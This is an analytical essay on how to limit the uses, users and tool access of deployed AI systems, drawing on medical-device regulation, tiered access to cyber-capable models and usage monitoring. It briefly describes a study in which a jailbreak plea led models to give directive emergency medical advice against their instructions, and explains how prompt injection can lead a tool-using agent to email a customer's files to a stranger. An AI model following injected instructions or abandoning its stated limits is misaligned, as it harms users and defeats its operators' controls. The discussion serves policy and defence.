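These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI mainly address who counts as the provider of a model. Whether a company that modifies a model counts as a provider depends on how much computing power it uses for further training, so a customer that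 only changes what the model is used for would never qualify.

### A limit written into the instructions

Medicine is the best place to see whether a use limit holds, because regulators there already distinguish closely between uses. American law defines a medical device partly by its intended use, such as diagnosis or treatment. Most general-purpose models come with a disclaimer that they are not for medical advice, so the FDA does not regulate them as devices.

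Software that supports doctors' decisions can also fall outside the definition of a device if, among other conditions, it gives general recommendations whose basis the doctor can check. It becomes a device if it gives a specific directive on diagnosis or treatment, or if it advises in an emergency, when the doctor has no time to check. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether two models would give only non-device support when told to.

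The researchers used 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 and wrote scenarios for cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. Each scenario began with a prompt that described the model as a support tool without FDA authorisation. The prompt limited the model to providing information to support a health professional's decision, and its advice could not replace or direct the professional's judgement. The researchers then asked about preventive care, and next about an emergency such as a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, in which the user claimed to be an intern who didn't know what to do. They ran each scenario five times, giving 25 answers per model for each kind of request. They then repeated everything with a longer prompt that included 48 examples from FDA guidance.

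| Request | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Emergency, with the intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The percentages are the share of final answers that contained device-like advice. They exclude four preventive-care answers that Llama-3 began with such advice under the short prompt, then replaced with an apology. The examples did not help in emergencies. After the intern's plea, Llama-3 gave device-like advice in 19 of 25 answers with the examples, compared with 9 of 25 without them.

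Both models are long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers also tested only written instructions, without a separate filter, on models whose makers had never offered them for this job. Still, a developer can't assume that a limit works just because it is in the instructions. The reviewer of the coding agent would have to send it hospital work and see how it responds.

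Going out of scope was not always bad, however. For a cardiac arrest, GPT-4 suggested calling emergency services and preparing for resuscitation, and a model that refused to say so would be worse. But Weissman and colleagues' table lists giving aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose, which is hard to reconcile with their judgment that all the suggestions were clinically appropriate. Aspirin can worsen strokes caused by bleeding.

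The preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024), described the same kind of answer as a violation of FDA requirements. The published article calls it "device-like", which is more accurate because an answer can serve the same function as a device without making the model legally a device.

### Testing competence instead of listing uses

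On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with comments due by 19 October. The agency thinks these devices can receive and produce too wide a range of material for anyone to test a representative sample, so it is considering an approach loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

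A device would first take the equivalent of an exam. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) lists five areas for it: clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour, communication and the ability to perform across different settings and populations. The device would then be tested in conditions closer to practice, which could involve old patient records, actors playing patients, or a shadow deployment alongside real care. The pass mark might be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. The FDA would examine the finished device as people will use it, not just the foundation model.

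The amount of evidence could depend on the risk, which the FDA would place on a grid. One axis is how much the software does, from giving information to acting unsupervised, and the other is how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be.

A system that takes a competence test still needs a stated use. Under the FDA's approach, examiners would test the device for its intended use, and the agency lists uncertainty about the bounds of that use as a risk of generative AI. But the stated use can be broader than a list of permitted questions, because the examiners test a sample of tasks from a field, as a medical exam tests a sample of medical knowledge. For the coding agent, a reviewer could compare its database work with that of a median database programmer and approve it for all database work if it does as well.

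The FDA's discussion paper proposes no policy and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal authority for these ideas, according to *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that introduces it. The law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the paper also leaves open which generative functions count as devices and how much evidence each part of the grid would require. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, objects in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the FDA skipped the earlier question of how to write a specification for software whose output varies. Makers normally derive their pass marks from a specification of what the device must do. There is also little experience to learn from. No device on the US market uses generative AI in a regulated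 way, according to MedTech Dive. *Blocking the Reflection*, a review of AI in mental health, found one generative AI system for decisions about individual patients that had device status in the EU as of January 2026.

Some health policy researchers would go further and license clinical AI as states license doctors. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) notes that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks, while a language model can support many kinds of diagnosis and treatment. As CHLPI, Harvard Law School's centre for health law, describes the scheme, the developer would obtain a licence for the base model, and the licensing authority would set its scope of practice. The model would have to reach minimum scores in the areas within that scope, complete a period of supervised practice in an accredited clinic, and be retested regularly.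 The authority could demand fixes, or suspend or revoke the licence, and would keep a public database of disciplined models. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health economics institute, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for higher-risk functions, and the developer would become liable as the model gained autonomy.

A doctor's licence doesn't need a list of uses because other institutions limit what the doctor does. In most American states, a dermatologist may legally perform heart surgery, but no hospital would allow it and no insurer would cover it. No similar institution limits what a chatbot does, so the authority's "scope of practice" would have to set those limits, which would make it a list of uses again. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside the proposal, calls the proposal a clever thought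 experiment but doubts that it will be easy to decide who is responsible for a model or to find regulators with the expertise.

An exam can also mislead if it tests the model alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes a trial in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios with the help of either a language model or a source of their choice. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than the comparison group. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and newer ones may get more out of a confused patient. But the gap arose in the conversation between person and model, which such an exam leaves out. The FDA raises the option of testing the clinician and the device as a team.

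### What a developer gains by stating less

All these schemes rely on the developer's own statement of purpose. Cato Institute's *AI and Health Care*, from a libertarian think tank that wants lighter regulation, argues that the cost of FDA review pushes companies to understate what their products can do. It puts that cost at a few hundred thousand dollars for the simplest software and tens of millions for a high-risk device that needs clinical trials. Its main example is ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT that can connect to a user's health records. In Cato's account, OpenAI tailored the product to fit a legal exemption for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Cato adds that developers hesitate to make their general chatbots better at medicine because the FDA could take that as evidence that they intend the chatbots for medical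 use.

Martin and Peile, writing for a Harvard health law centre, conclude that the same product's intended use does include diagnosis from symptoms, and that the FDA should step in. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) similarly argues that a mental health model that functions like a therapist should be regulated as a medical device. The two sides disagree about whether there should be more or less review, but both think the product's stated purpose is a bad guide to what it does.

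Judging a system by its function would remove developers' incentive to say little about its intended use. It would also make every capable chatbot a medical device, since the models Weissman tested gave device-like advice though nobody sold them for that purpose. Cato suggests that the FDA hold off on enforcement if the developer discloses how people use the model, reports harm and updates the agency on performance. That seems a reasonable compromise for health questions to a general chatbot, where the use is already widespread and nobody could stop it. The same conditions are too weak for a hospital system that writes to patients' records.

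Stating what a system will be used for also doesn't guarantee a demanding review. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) reports that the FDA has allowed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices onto the market, 96 per cent of them because they were substantially equivalent to an existing product. A use limit for the coding agent would do little if the reviewer approved the agent for hospital work because an earlier agent had been approved for it.

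### Finding out what people do with it

Developers can check their stated uses against real ones by having a language model sort conversations. Anthropic's system, Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, first extracts features such as the topic from each conversation. It then groups similar conversations, drops very small groups, and describes the rest without private details, so that analysts don't see individual users. In a million conversations from Claude's consumer service, the largest group was web and mobile app development, at just over 10 per cent. In a test on invented conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with about 94 per cent accuracy.

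OpenAI's counterpart, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), used automated classifiers to sort about a million conversations. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of use, and programming only about 4 per cent. Around 6 per cent concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care. That category could include both a marathon training plan and a question about chest pain, though only the second comes near a medical use. These methods are good at measuring how topics shift over time, and would have revealed a rise in database work among the coding agent's customers, but they are less good at drawing the distinctions a use limit needs.

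Both studies covered consumer accounts. Business use is harder to monitor and more likely to need a review. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. Others buy the model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, which handles the requests and holds whatever logs exist. If the hypothetical hospital group bought the agent that way, the developer might learn only how much the group was billed. A classifier can still label each request as it comes in and store only the label, but then nobody can check later whether the label was right.

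### An agent that stops at the edge of its domain

The agent itself could check whether it is within its operating scope, which avoids sending customer data elsewhere. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for banks as part of a written profile of each deployed agent. The lead author, Mike Hsu, was until recently the acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. The profile gives each agent an operational design domain, defined by factors including the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. The draft lists 52 candidate use cases in nine lines of business, from retail banking to insurance.

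An agent should detect when a request, resource or situation lies outside its assessed domain, and halt, refuse or refer it to a person, as the profile specifies. For example, a market research agent should refuse instructions to act on margin calls, which are demands that a client put up more money to cover a trade. Each profile also states what the claim excludes, and a move into a new domain normally voids the claim.

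The best feature of the proposal is that its claim can be proved false. If the agent carries on after leaving its domain, the claim is false, however well the agent did the work. Testers can measure this by sending the agent out-of-domain requests in the bank's own environment, and an independent assessor can repeat the test. At the lowest of the three levels of assurance, though, nobody tests the agent, and the bank only compiles its own documents and settings.

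Hsu and colleagues published the proposal as a working draft, without trial results. An agent that monitors its own boundary may be relying on the same kind of written instruction that GPT-4 and Llama-3 failed to follow in the 2024 medical study. The draft also calls for human approval and limits on tools and credentials. A bank's agent has one job, so a margin call stands out more than it would to a chatbot. Almost no request would stand out to a general coding agent, because querying patient data and querying parcel data take much the same code.

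### Rare uses and false alarms

When out-of-scope conversations are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false, whether the detector is a separate classifier or the agent itself. Suppose the hypothetical agent handles 1 million conversations a month, of which 0.1 per cent, or 1,000, are out of scope. A detector with 90 per cent sensitivity that wrongly flags 1 per cent of in-scope conversations would correctly flag 900 conversations and wrongly flag 9,990.

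- Correct flags: 0.9 × 1,000 = 900
- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990
- Share of flags that are correct: 900 ÷ 10,890, or about 8 per cent

If a person needs five minutes to check each flag, checking the month's flags takes about 900 hours, which is full-time work for five or six people. The detector still misses 100 cases. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.1 per cent, would make nearly half the flags correct, but a stricter detector usually also misses more cases.

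At this error rate, an agent that halted its own work would stop 9,990 legitimate tasks a month, and customers would soon ask for a way to turn the feature off.

The total number of flags is also a weak signal of expansion. If out-of-scope use doubled to 2,000 conversations, flags would rise by only 8 per cent, from 10,890 to 11,780. A detector update that raised the false alarm rate from 1 to 1.09 per cent would cause about the same increase.

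Counting flags by customer works much better, because a change of use tends to come from a few customers and to recur once it starts. Suppose all 1,000 out-of-scope conversations belong to the hospital group, which had 2,000 conversations that month. The detector would flag about 910 of the group's conversations, or 46 per cent, compared with 1 per cent of other customers' conversations. The developer could then phone the group to find out whether its use had changed. The method fails for someone who goes out of scope only once, such as an intruder making a single request, and for customers whose requests the developer never sees.

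### A use limit for the coding agent

For the invented agent, a limit on use might read:

- The agent is for writing, changing and testing web applications and their database queries, in software that the customer runs for its own business.
- Database work may make up no more than a tenth of a customer's tasks in any month.
- The agent may not work on software that stores patients' records or recommends treatment, that scores or selects pupils, job applicants or borrowers, or that controls physical machinery.
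- The customer names each application in the contract, with a line on what it does and who relies on it, and asks the developer before adding another.
- If a request appears to involve excluded software, the agent stops, tells the user which exclusion applies, and refers the matter to a named person at the customer.
- The developer counts out-of-scope flags for each customer every month and contacts any customer above 5 per cent. A customer may refuse to have its text stored but may not opt out of the count.

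The cap on database work is based on the January tests, in which one in twenty tasks involved databases. Under the hypothetical error rates used earlier, a customer at the cap would have about 2.9 damaging errors per 1,000 tasks, compared with about 2 in the tests. A reviewer might accept that difference or ask for more database tests first. The 5 per cent threshold is well above the 1 per cent that false alarms would produce, but a gym whose membership records resemble patient records might exceed it every month and need a note on its file.

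The exclusion for scoring pupils is the hardest to enforce through the agent, because a program that sorts rows by a number may give no sign of what the rows represent. The agent could write such a program for the schools without flagging it. The developer would learn of the use only from the entry in the contract, so to enforce this exclusion it depends on the schools to describe the application honestly.

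## Limiting who may use it

A limit on uses won't distinguish an intruder from an administrator who sends the same request, but the developer can also check who is asking. AI companies already do this for hacking skills by selling everyone a restricted version of a model and giving vetted users access to more of its abilities.

### One model under two names

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations only. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". A certificate for the model would cover both, but a certificate for the system would need two scopes.

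Fable's filters block high-risk security work, such as writing working attacks, and most biology research. When a filter in the current version, 5.2, stops a request, an older and weaker Anthropic model answers it (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Mythos relaxes those filters for security teams and for life scientists, who apply through separate programmes.

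Anthropic reached this arrangement in steps. It first gave Mythos Preview, which it had held back from general release, to about 50 participants in its Project Glasswing programme, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. On 2 June it added 150 more, among them power, water and health care companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explained that a wider release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

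A week later the company released Fable 5 to the public with new filters, and gave Glasswing members Mythos 5, the same network with some filters lifted. It had tuned the filters to err on the side of blocking too much. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that they were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Some of the requests that triggered them were harmless, and the company probably accepted this loss of precision to get strong safeguards.

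Export controls then cut off Mythos 5 for a time, and Mythos 5.1 went at first only to certain American organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger Cyber Verification Program, which any security team can apply to join. By the end of that month Interact Software, which makes staff intranets, had announced in *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to strengthen enterprise intranet security* (2026) that it had Mythos 5.1. On 1 December Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the American public sector through a government cloud service, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

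### How Anthropic checks applicants

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the programme's three tiers in detail. *Penetration testing* means trying to break into a system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main checks | What it allows | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie; registration details for a business | Analysing malware, investigating break-ins, confirming that a weakness is real | No default limit |
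| Red Team Access | Organisations | As above, plus proof of an established testing team and background checks on staff | Penetration testing, writing working attacks | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | As above, plus a detailed review with the US government | Authorised tests on power grids, flight systems and payments between banks | 25 |

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates and show recent work for a client. Every tier still forbids some activities, including extortion and mass destruction of data, and Anthropic normally keeps members' requests to look for misuse.

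The same model will do very different things depending on the user's access tier. *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5, which the public can also use, five times on each of ten multi-stage hacking challenges. Without approval, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34. The test is small, Anthropic chose the challenges, and the results show only that the filters follow the tiers. They don't show whether Anthropic puts the right people in each tier, which matters because someone wrongly given Red Team Access would get a model that completed about two-thirds of these attempts.

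### OpenAI's limits on Astra

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, after it showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Ordinary customers can now use Astra, with the standard filters, to review their code and repair weaknesses. People who want fewer refusals apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders, which has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced testing.

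Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue, while businesses can apply for Blue or Red. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others, and a purchase doesn't guarantee approval. A Blue user gets fewer refusals on Astra only inside an organisation that OpenAI has approved for Red. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red itself, and GPT-6 Cyber, which is specialised for security work, requires a separate approval. Approved users also have to switch the extra access on.

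OpenAI has widened this access since the spring, though unevenly. In April it was expanding an earlier programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. An earlier version of the tier table didn't list Astra among the models on which Blue users met fewer refusals, so the exception for Red-approved organisations seems to loosen the rules. But a Blue user who upgrades to GPT-6.2 Astra loses the extra access because the rule for that model is tighter.

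### Shared accounts, passed-on access and children

A developer approves a person or a company but sees only an account. Someone who was not approved may be using that account after stealing it, buying it or borrowing it from a colleague.

Stronger sign-in methods help protect against account theft. OpenAI requires physical security keys for its most capable cyber models, according to FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*, because the keys are hard to copy, which makes a compromised account harder to resell. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* also removes recovery by email and text message, which a thief could use to bypass the key. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require sign-in that resists fake login pages even for its lowest tier, and will no longer let that tier use API keys, the long passwords that programs use to connect.

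None of this stops an approved user from deliberately sharing access. The user can lend the key or type in requests for a friend. A developer might notice that an account is active around the clock or connects from two continents within an hour, but a careful user selling access could avoid both.

Access can also be wider than intended even when everyone follows the rules. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval for Defense Access applies to every user, so a firm that applies for one security specialist also unlocks malware analysis for everyone else on the plan. Anthropic's larger plans let an administrator limit access by role. In the two higher tiers on its API console, a customer that exceeds its user cap loses the extra access in all its workspaces.

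A deployer that builds the model into its own product can bring in thousands of people whom the developer never checked. Anthropic therefore approves each such service separately. A security firm may use the model to write reports for clients if its own staff run the model and review what they send. It may sell a defensive product if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Products that let customers write their own prompts are not yet eligible. OpenAI bans extending Daybreak to outside users, but it runs a partner programme for companies that want to build its cyber abilities into what they sell.

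In the invented case, the retailer might put the coding agent on a web page for its suppliers. The developer's logs would still show one customer, with more requests than before.

A date-of-birth box is a weak way to keep children out. In a 2024 survey, the British regulator Ofcom found that 22 per cent of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had given an age of 18 or over. Even a strict identity check at sign-up doesn't help when a parent verifies the account and a 13-year-old then uses it.

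### How well the checks work

The usual remote identity check compares a photo on an official document with a selfie. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial products on 3,991 people. One of the better products wrongly rejected about 10.5 per cent (±4.5 points) of genuine users, at similar rates across demographic groups. At that rate, it would turn away about 1,050 of 10,000 honest defenders on their first attempt. Another product rejected Black people and people with darker skin more often than others.

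For a model that can write attacks, admitting an impostor is a more serious error than rejecting a genuine applicant. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states on its programme's help page how often this happens. Even a perfect document check would establish only who the applicant is. A penetration tester with a real passport and certificate can still misuse the model, so the requirement to retain members' requests matters as much as the ID check.

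Age checks have a different problem, because software has to estimate age from a face. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared algorithms in 2024 and found that the lowest average error on a common set of visa photos had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years. That is still too imprecise to enforce a minimum age of 18, since a 16-year-old who looks three years older would pass. Services can instead ask anyone who looks under 25 for a document, which catches more children but also makes many adults in their early twenties prove their age.

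In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from account behaviour, such as the hours of use. Unlike a check at sign-up, this can detect a later change of user. But it needs a long record of what people do, so it will be least reliable for new accounts.

### When the users change and nobody decides anything

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in March 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. At least 700 million of the later users, or 58 per cent, were therefore not weekly users in March 2025. An assessment based on the March 2025 users would have covered only a minority of those using the product in September 2026. The user base could change this much without OpenAI opening a new market or changing a rule.

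Later users may also differ from early ones. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* found that, among users with typically masculine or feminine first names, the share with feminine names rose from 37 per cent in January 2024 to 52 per cent in July 2025. It also found that use was growing fastest in poorer countries. A reviewer who had tested the product mainly on English-speaking men in rich countries would have had good reason to test again.

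The same drift could make the invented coding agent more dangerous. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 changes it proposes have a serious fault. A professional programmer spots and rejects 18 of them, and an office manager who can't read code rejects 2. Among programmers, whom the reviewer tested, 2 faults per 1,000 get through. If office managers come to make 30 per cent of the requests, the figure is

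0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 18 = 6.8,

more than three times as many, from the same agent.

To notice this, a developer needs to know the mix of users at the time of the review and compare it with the mix today. Lenders have a standard measure for the same problem, the population stability index:

PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is group *i*'s share of users at the time of the assessment and aᵢ is its share now. By a common rule of thumb, an index under 0.1 means the mix of users is stable, and one over 0.25 means it has changed substantially. If programmers fell from 90 to 70 per cent of the agent's users and everyone else rose from 10 to 30, the index would be about 0.27.

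The index is poor at detecting changes in small groups. If the share of users who are school pupils rose tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the index would be only about 0.02. A developer should therefore separately count each group it worries about, however small.

The developer also has to find out who belongs to which group. Country, language and industry come from the account, but job titles have to come from the customer or a survey. Behaviour can fill some gaps. For example, a user who accepts a 400-line change within three seconds hasn't read it, whatever their title. The developer could also track how often each group later reverses changes it accepted. Reversals are a more direct sign of harm, though people who can't read code may never discover that a change needed reversing.

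### Defenders shut out

Vetting burdens honest people. Axios found in August that many defenders had met high refusal rates from the leading models. Some of the burden falls on work unrelated to security. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post based on Anthropic's own table, attributes the gap to cyber filters interfering with tasks that had no cyber content.

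A larger complaint is that AI companies now help to choose which defenders have the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that this is because access to models has become a competitive advantage in security, alongside talent and data. The advantage can be big. According to unwire.hk, the consultancy Booz Allen, a Glasswing member, told Anthropic that one analyst with Mythos Preview reviewed eight live systems in 12 days, work that used to take a larger team months. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion, and a rejected applicant's main remedy is to apply again after seven days.

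Some security workers object to wide access instead. In Reddit comments collected in Cybernews' *Reddit cybersecurity pros fear Anthropic's AI plan could hollow out cyber*, they worried that free tools would make the industry dependent on a few suppliers and remove the junior jobs in which people learn the trade.

The reply to the complaint about access is that without vetting, everyone gets the same version, so either attackers receive a tool that completed 34 of 50 hacking trials or defenders lose it too. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) makes this point about skills useful to both attackers and defenders. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified weaknesses in their own systems between April and July 2026, so restricted access helped defenders considerably. The partners reported that number themselves, and Anthropic hasn't published how many they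 have fixed.

Developers can also help some defenders without vetting them. Anthropic (2026) now offers open-source projects free scans by its strongest models. Its Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for weaknesses, without joining the verification programme. Here Anthropic limits what the model does, so it has less need to check who is asking. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests than its predecessor, with safeguards that Anthropic says are as robust.

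This answers the complaint about refusals better than the one about power. Checking users seems right for abilities this dangerous, at least while attackers can't get the same abilities elsewhere. But that doesn't mean the seller alone should decide who passes. Anthropic already accepts outside credentials, such as accreditation by the testing body CREST, as evidence for Red Team Access, and an outside body could also hear appeals.

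### A user limit for the coding agent

The developer of the invented agent might write its user limit like this:

- Only employees and contractors of a business customer may use the agent. Each must be 18 or over and have a personal account on the company's domain, with a sign-in method that resists fake login pages.
- The person who accepts changes must be a working programmer. The customer names these people and updates the list every quarter.
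- A customer may not offer the agent to its own customers, suppliers or pupils. Each product that would do so needs separate approval.
- Requests to break into computers stay blocked, except for a named team of up to ten people whose identity, employer and authority to test the developer has checked.
- Every month the developer compares the mix of roles, countries and industries with the mix at the last review. It tells the reviewer if the stability index passes 0.25, or if more than 1 per cent of accounts appear to belong to people who can't read code.
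- It also reports any doubling of the number of users since the last review, even if the mix looks the same.

The last condition is there because the developer may not track the group that matters. When the number doubles, the reviewer could interview 100 randomly chosen recent users and ask what they do for a living and who checks the agent's work.

The chain of schools would probably run into the age rule first, since a computing teacher has an obvious reason to let a class try the agent. The teacher could demonstrate it from a staff account without breaking the limit, as long as a programmer accepted its changes. The reviewer would want to watch some 15-year-olds use it before letting the pupils sign in themselves.

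## Limiting its tools and computer access

In the January tests, the hypothetical coding agent edited files and ran tests in a copy of the customer's code. When the retailer connected it to live servers, its job and its users stayed the same, but its mistakes could now affect real shoppers. Limits on uses and users would not cover that change, so the scope also has to state which tools and systems the agent can access.

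### How text becomes an action

A language model only produces text. A *tool* is a function in the surrounding software that the model can call by writing the tool's name and inputs in an agreed format. The software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next step.

Suppose the hypothetical agent writes a one-line command to delete old orders from a database and gets the date wrong. In a chat window, a programmer reads the command and may notice the mistake. If the agent has a tool that runs database commands, the command deletes the orders before anyone reads it. The agent is equally likely to get the date wrong in both cases.

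Tools can also be more dangerous together than apart. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, explains how this works for *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping an agent will follow them. An agent that reads the open web is more likely to encounter such instructions, but it can only carry them out if it has tools that can take actions. An agent that can browse, open the customer's files and send email could be tricked into emailing the files to a stranger. A reviewer who approved the three tools one at a time would probably miss this risk.

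### A scale for tool access

A written limit needs levels defined clearly enough that two people would assign the same one. The scale below has five levels, with examples from the invented agent.

| Level | Access | What the agent does | What a mistake could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | No tools | Suggests code in a chat window | A programmer copies a bad suggestion |
| T1 | Read only | Reads the customer's code and answers questions | A user sees a file they shouldn't |
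| T2 | Write within one workspace | Edits a copy and runs its tests | Someone has to restore the copy |
| T3 | Open internet | Downloads software, posts on websites | The customer's code leaks, or strangers suffer harm |
| T4 | Credentials and payments | Logs in to live servers, pays suppliers | The customer loses orders or money, perhaps for good |

The agent's level is the highest any of its tools can reach. In January it was at T2, and the retailer moved it to T4.

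The number of tools is a poor guide to the level. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, counted between one and at least 109 built-in tools per agent. The agent with one tool isn't the most restricted, because that tool is a command line, which can do almost anything the computer allows. A command line is at T2 in a sealed copy of the code and at T4 on a live server with a saved password. Another agent, Hermes, has 69 built-in tools but shows the model a different selection on each platform, so a reviewer would have to ask which tools it shows in the customer's set-up.

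The order of the top two levels is only approximate. An agent with the password to one small database and no internet connection may be less dangerous than one that can post anywhere online. A reviewer could treat internet access and credentials as separate permissions, and an agent with both would need the most careful testing.

### How customers add tools

Most tools now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and that OpenAI and Google also support (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). An *MCP server* is a small program that publishes one or more tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a list of inputs. When a customer connects a model to the server, the model receives the full list of tools and can choose from it. A programmer can often add a server with a single command.

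Permission settings then determine which tools the agent may use without asking. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a settings file can allow or block specific narrow tools, while riskier general ones, such as fetching data from websites, need the user's approval. Another mode skips these approval requests. The settings help careful customers, but because customers control them, the developer of the invented agent can't rely on them unless it also runs the software that enforces them.

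A scope that bans tools by name would not work well either. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) found 18 tools, from different servers, that send email through Gmail under names like "gmail_send" and "send_via_gmail". A ban would have to list all 18 and would miss any added later. It is easier to list the tools the agent may use and refuse everything else.

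### The shift towards tools that act

Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured which tools people were installing. He searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, for servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model removed entries that weren't working servers, leaving 19,388 of the 73,338 candidates, with 177,436 tools in total. The model then sorted the tools into *perception* tools, which read data, *reasoning* tools, which analyse it, and *action* tools, which change something outside the agent. Stein also had monthly download figures for 3,854 of the servers from the two main public libraries of software packages.

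| Share of downloads | November 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools | 27% | 65% |
| Action tools, from registered companies only | 21% | 71% |
| General-purpose tools | 41% | 50% |

General-purpose tools work in an open-ended environment, such as a web browser or a command line. They account for most of the rise in action tools, and 94 per cent of downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that act. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Most action tools still supported work with moderate consequences, such as running computer systems. Even in high-stakes professions, they tended to do the safer parts of the work. For example, medical tools processed images but did not authorise prescriptions.

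The figures count downloads, so they show what developers install better than what agents do. A downloaded server might be used thousands of times or never. The method also counts each download as one use of every tool on the server, so a browser server with many clicking tools has a large effect on the totals. Ready-made connections inside chatbots aren't counted. The shift is probably too large for these problems alone to explain, but 65 per cent is not the share of agents' work that changes something.

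The collection is also far from complete. The study that found the 18 Gmail tools reported in October 2026 that Stein's set was roughly 13 per cent of the tools it extracted, which implies a total of about 1.4 million. Some of the difference must be growth since February, and some comes from searching in more places.

Stein checked the language model's sorting against people's judgements. Fourteen people each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time on whether a tool reads, reasons or acts. Six people agreed with it 72 per cent of the time on whether a server was general-purpose, which is only fair agreement after allowing for chance. A scope that said "no web browser" would therefore start fewer arguments than one that said "no general-purpose tools".

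### Who can see a new tool

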